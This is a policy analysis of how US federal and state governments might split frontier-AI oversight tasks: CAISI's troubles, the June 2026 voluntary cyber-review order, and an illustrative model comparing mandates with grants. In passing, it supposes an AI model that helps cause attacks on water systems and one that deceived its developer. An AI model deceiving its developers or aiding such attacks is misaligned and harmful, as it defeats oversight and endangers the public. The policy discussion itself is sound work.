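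The House science committee unanimously advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him that the experts the centre needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Kratsios wanted to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". That could work for testing, where recent experience at a developer is an advantage, although testers who expect to return to a developer have a reason not to upset it.

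The centre's leadership has been unstable too. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. By November, the head of the parent agency was filling in and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money, and both could be right.

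### The voluntary reviews of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered a second system of federal model reviews, run mainly by security agencies. He had put off an earlier version in May because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

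1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
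5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences early.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and by its own terms the order cannot be used to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. If reviewers found on the 29th day that a model could take over water plants, they could urge the developer to wait, but the order would give them no power to make it wait.

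The reviews cover only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology might not qualify. Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lead the work and only consult the Commerce Department. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nonetheless thought the reviews might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, because so much of the government's expertise is there.

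A different part of the order, which covers states, gave CISA 30 days to issue guidance that would help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An Ohio water utility might obtain a frontier model and use it to search its own software for weaknesses. The provision that lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers doesn't mention states, and the order wouldn't require anyone to tell the utility if a different model was good at breaking into water systems.

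### A rule with invented numbers

The earlier finding that coercion helps mainly with uncommitted governments can be turned into a simple rule. The illustration below uses made-up effort scores to show how the parts fit together. "Mandate" here has to mean the strongest lawful pressure, such as a conditional grant.

Let *c* be the share of states that are committed. Let *G* be the effort that a mandate gains from each uncommitted state, compared with facilitation, and *D* the effort it loses from each committed one. The mandate produces more total effort when

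(1 − *c*) × *G* > *c* × *D*,

which is the same as *c* < *G* / (*G* + *D*).

Suppose an uncommitted state makes an effort of 60 under a mandate and 20 under facilitation, while a committed state makes an effort of 70 under a mandate and 80 under facilitation. The mandate then raises each uncommitted state's effort by 40 (*G*) and lowers each committed state's effort by 10 (*D*), so it produces more total effort if the share of committed states (*c*) is below 0.8. With 10 committed states out of 50, total effort is 3,100 under the mandate and 1,600 under facilitation.

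Suppose the uncommitted states also lack staff, so that their effort under a mandate reaches only 25 instead of 60. Their effort under facilitation stays at 20, because states that are barely trying don't need more staff than they have. *G* falls to 5, and the mandate wins only if *c* is below one third. With the same 10 committed states, the mandate still wins, but by 1,700 to 1,600.

The mandate's lead is so small that facilitation would overtake it by winning over just two of the 40 uncommitted states, which would raise its total to 1,720. In the original example, with well-staffed states, facilitation would have to win over 26. Low capacity therefore weakens the case for pressure, because pressure gets less out of reluctant states and facilitation has to win over fewer states to do better.

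Authority is harder to fit into the formula. If no state has a legal right to examine a model, an effort of 60 achieves no more than an effort of 20, so the choice between pressure and help hardly matters until a legislature grants access.

If only the three states with frontier laws are committed, *c* is 0.06, and the mandate does better with either set of numbers. That result comes from adding up what every state does, which is the wrong measure for several frontier AI tasks, so it isn't necessarily a strong argument for pressing the other 47 states.

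### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

Economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) distinguishes three ways individual efforts can combine into something everyone shares. Usually, the result depends on the sum of the efforts. It can also depend on the largest one, as when several missile batteries fire at one incoming warhead and a single hit is enough. Or it can depend on the smallest, as on an imagined low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast and the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest.

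Take three states, one of them committed, and the same invented scores:

| Policy | Efforts of the three states | Sum | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | 80, 20, 20 | 120 | 80 | 20 |
| Mandate | 70, 60, 60 | 190 | 70 | 60 |
| Mandate, with low capacity in the uncommitted states | 70, 25, 25 | 120 | 70 | 25 |

Facilitation is better than mandates whenever the result depends only on the state that does the most, no matter how many other states are uncommitted. Publishing safety frameworks is close to this case, because people in every state can already read the frameworks published under California's disclosure rule.

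If the result depends on the weakest state's effort, a mandate does much better than facilitation among well-staffed states. When capacity is low, the mandate scores 25 and facilitation 20, but that advantage may be worthless if both fall short of the level safety requires. The weak states would need money and trained people before pressure could do much good.

When nobody can compel them, people tend to provide too little of anything shared. Hirshleifer also argued that this problem is worse when only the best effort counts, because each person hopes somebody else will make it, and milder when the weakest effort counts, because anyone who slacks off also worsens the result for himself. For frontier AI, this suggests that states left to themselves are unlikely to pay for a first-rate testing laboratory, since each would prefer to use another state's. They have more reason to prepare their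 own hospitals, provided they think the danger is real.

### Five tasks and five instruments

The five tasks below need quite different combinations of staff and legal power. Some of the classifications are debatable.

| Task | What the result mostly depends on | Capacity needed | Authority needed | Instrument that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Best effort | A few analysts who follow how developers train models | Power to define whom the law covers | A published federal definition that serves as a floor |
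| Testing models | Best effort | Specialist testers, secure computers and security clearances | A right to examine unreleased models | A well-funded federal centre that states can call on |
| Reporting incidents | Best effort for collecting reports, weakest for passing on warnings | A secure filing system and someone on call day and night | A duty on developers to report, and permission to share | A federal reporting duty with automatic warnings to states |
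| Enforcing duties | Sum, with diminishing returns | Lawyers, investigators and technical experts they can consult | Power to demand records and sue | An optional role for state attorneys general, with grants |
| Responding to emergencies | Weakest effort or sum, depending on the danger | Engineers, hospitals, emergency managers and regular practice | State power over utilities and federal power to suspend a model | Grants tied to joint exercises, and mutual aid between states |

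#### Setting thresholds

One well-chosen definition of a frontier model can serve the whole country, and repeating the analysis in every state would waste the time of scarce experts. California's legislators can already get advice on this from the state's Department of Technology, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Other states could use advice from a federal body in the same way.

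The definition would have to be public. The NSA's threshold for a "covered frontier model" rests on a classified process, so a state legislature may be unable to copy it into a statute, and a developer couldn't be sure whether its model was covered without asking. A threshold based on cyber skills would also be a poor fit for a law on catastrophic risk, because it leaves out biology.

A mistake in a single shared definition affects everybody. Federal officials might set the threshold so high that a favoured company escapes, or leave it unchanged while developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. This is the main reason for making the definition a floor. A state that thought it too narrow could cover more developers, though this would bring back some of the variation that companies complain about. That trade-off seems worthwhile as long as few states use the option.

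#### Testing models

The case for a single strong centre is better for testing than for any of the other tasks, because findings about a model apply in every state and few people can do the testing. The centre would need a legal right to examine a model without the developer's consent, and Congress could grant that right.

The danger is that a president or Congress could weaken the only good tester in the country. The centre's recent history supports this worry, since it has lost directors and stopped publishing while Congress was considering a larger budget for it. Politicians could also influence its work in subtler ways than suppressing a report. In March, the centre agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, evaluate AI models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* found it unclear whether those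 evaluations would look for the "ideological biases" that Trump had told agencies to avoid. If biosecurity specialists had to check chatbots for political bias, they would have less time to work on pathogens.

Putting the centre into law would help only partly. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress could also require the centre to send its results to cleared state officials, making it harder for a White House that disliked a finding to hide it.

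A second group of testers would be better protection, and some outside capacity already exists. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks that it had made with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Illinois's auditors and California's designated verifiers could add more capacity. The centre has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). These methods might make developers more willing to let a state's chosen expert examine a model.

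Private testing is not a full substitute for federal testing, because private testers depend on developers' goodwill or fees and may lack access to classified information. The argument for state law is therefore stronger when federal testing capacity is weak. A state that gives up its audit rule in exchange for federal testing should ask what happens if the testing stops.

#### Reporting incidents

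One competent office is enough to collect reports from every developer, and it will notice patterns that fifty offices with a few reports each would miss. Passing on warnings is different because every state at risk has to receive them. If eleven states learn that their water systems are at risk and a twelfth doesn't, people in the twelfth are no safer.

Congress should therefore require developers to report and a federal office to issue warnings. The states' role is small but hard to do without. Each state would need someone who can answer the phone at any hour and knows which utilities to call, and most emergency managers already have such a person. A modest grant could cover training, and federal officials could test the arrangement by sending a message.

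Wider sharing leads to more leaks, and a developer that expects its report to leak may describe the incident as vaguely as the law allows. This is a serious objection to sending everyone full reports, but a much weaker objection to sending warnings. An engineer in Ohio needs to know that someone may be altering chemical doses through a particular piece of software, but not which model was involved or how it deceived its developer.

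#### Enforcing duties

Additional enforcers make it more likely that someone will catch a violation, though each adds less than the one before. Suppose each state that investigates a developer has a one-in-five chance of finding a given violation. If three states investigate independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and with five states it is about 67%. The real gain would be smaller, because the states would read many of the same documents and tend to miss the same things.

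An optional role suits investigation because a state that investigates half-heartedly adds almost nothing. Compliance with a mandate would also be hard to check. Federal officials could count lawsuits, but a state under pressure to sue might bring easy cases about late paperwork and avoid the difficult ones.

Inexperienced states that volunteer to enforce the law can also do harm. If every attorney general enforces the same federal statute, a state with two overworked lawyers could lose a badly prepared case and set a precedent that protects developers in other states. That precedent might then block a case brought by California, with its eight proposed positions. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for shared technical experts and encouraging states to sue jointly, as attorneys general often do. To eliminate the risk, it would have to give federal lawyers control of every case, and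 states would then be unable to act when federal lawyers chose not to.

#### Responding to emergencies

The harm from an emergency depends more on the weakest state for some dangers than for others. If a model helps someone release a contagious pathogen, the state that is slowest to detect it may let it spread to all the others. In the water-utility case, a failure in Ohio poisons people in Ohio but doesn't affect Indiana's water, so the total harm is closer to the sum of the harm in each of the dozen states. In both cases, a poorly prepared state can't rely on California's preparation the way it can rely on California's disclosure rule.

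States can already borrow people and equipment from one another through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, created in 1996. A state that can't cope asks others for help and pays them back afterwards, as the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee describes. Ohio could borrow water engineers from a state that had already secured its own plants. This works well when a disaster strikes a few places, but if an AI model attacked every state at once, each would need its engineers at home.

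Mutual aid also starts too late to replace preparation, so it should be paired with grants for joint exercises. Congress could require participating states to join a yearly exercise and fix the failures it reveals. A state that did badly should keep its grant as long as it used the money to fix those failures.

The states that decline a voluntary grant may be the least prepared. Even if 45 states accept, the other five could undo much of the benefit when the threat is a contagious disease. The case for compulsion is therefore stronger here than in testing or thresholds, though a financial penalty would still take money from the states that most need it.

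If a state is unwilling, Congress could regulate its water systems directly. It could require every large system to be able to disconnect its controls and run by hand, and the rule could probably cover city-owned systems as long as it applied equally to private ones. Federal inspectors could watch an operator do it. The rule would not cover hospitals, police or public warnings, so the country would still depend on the state that had declined the grant for those.
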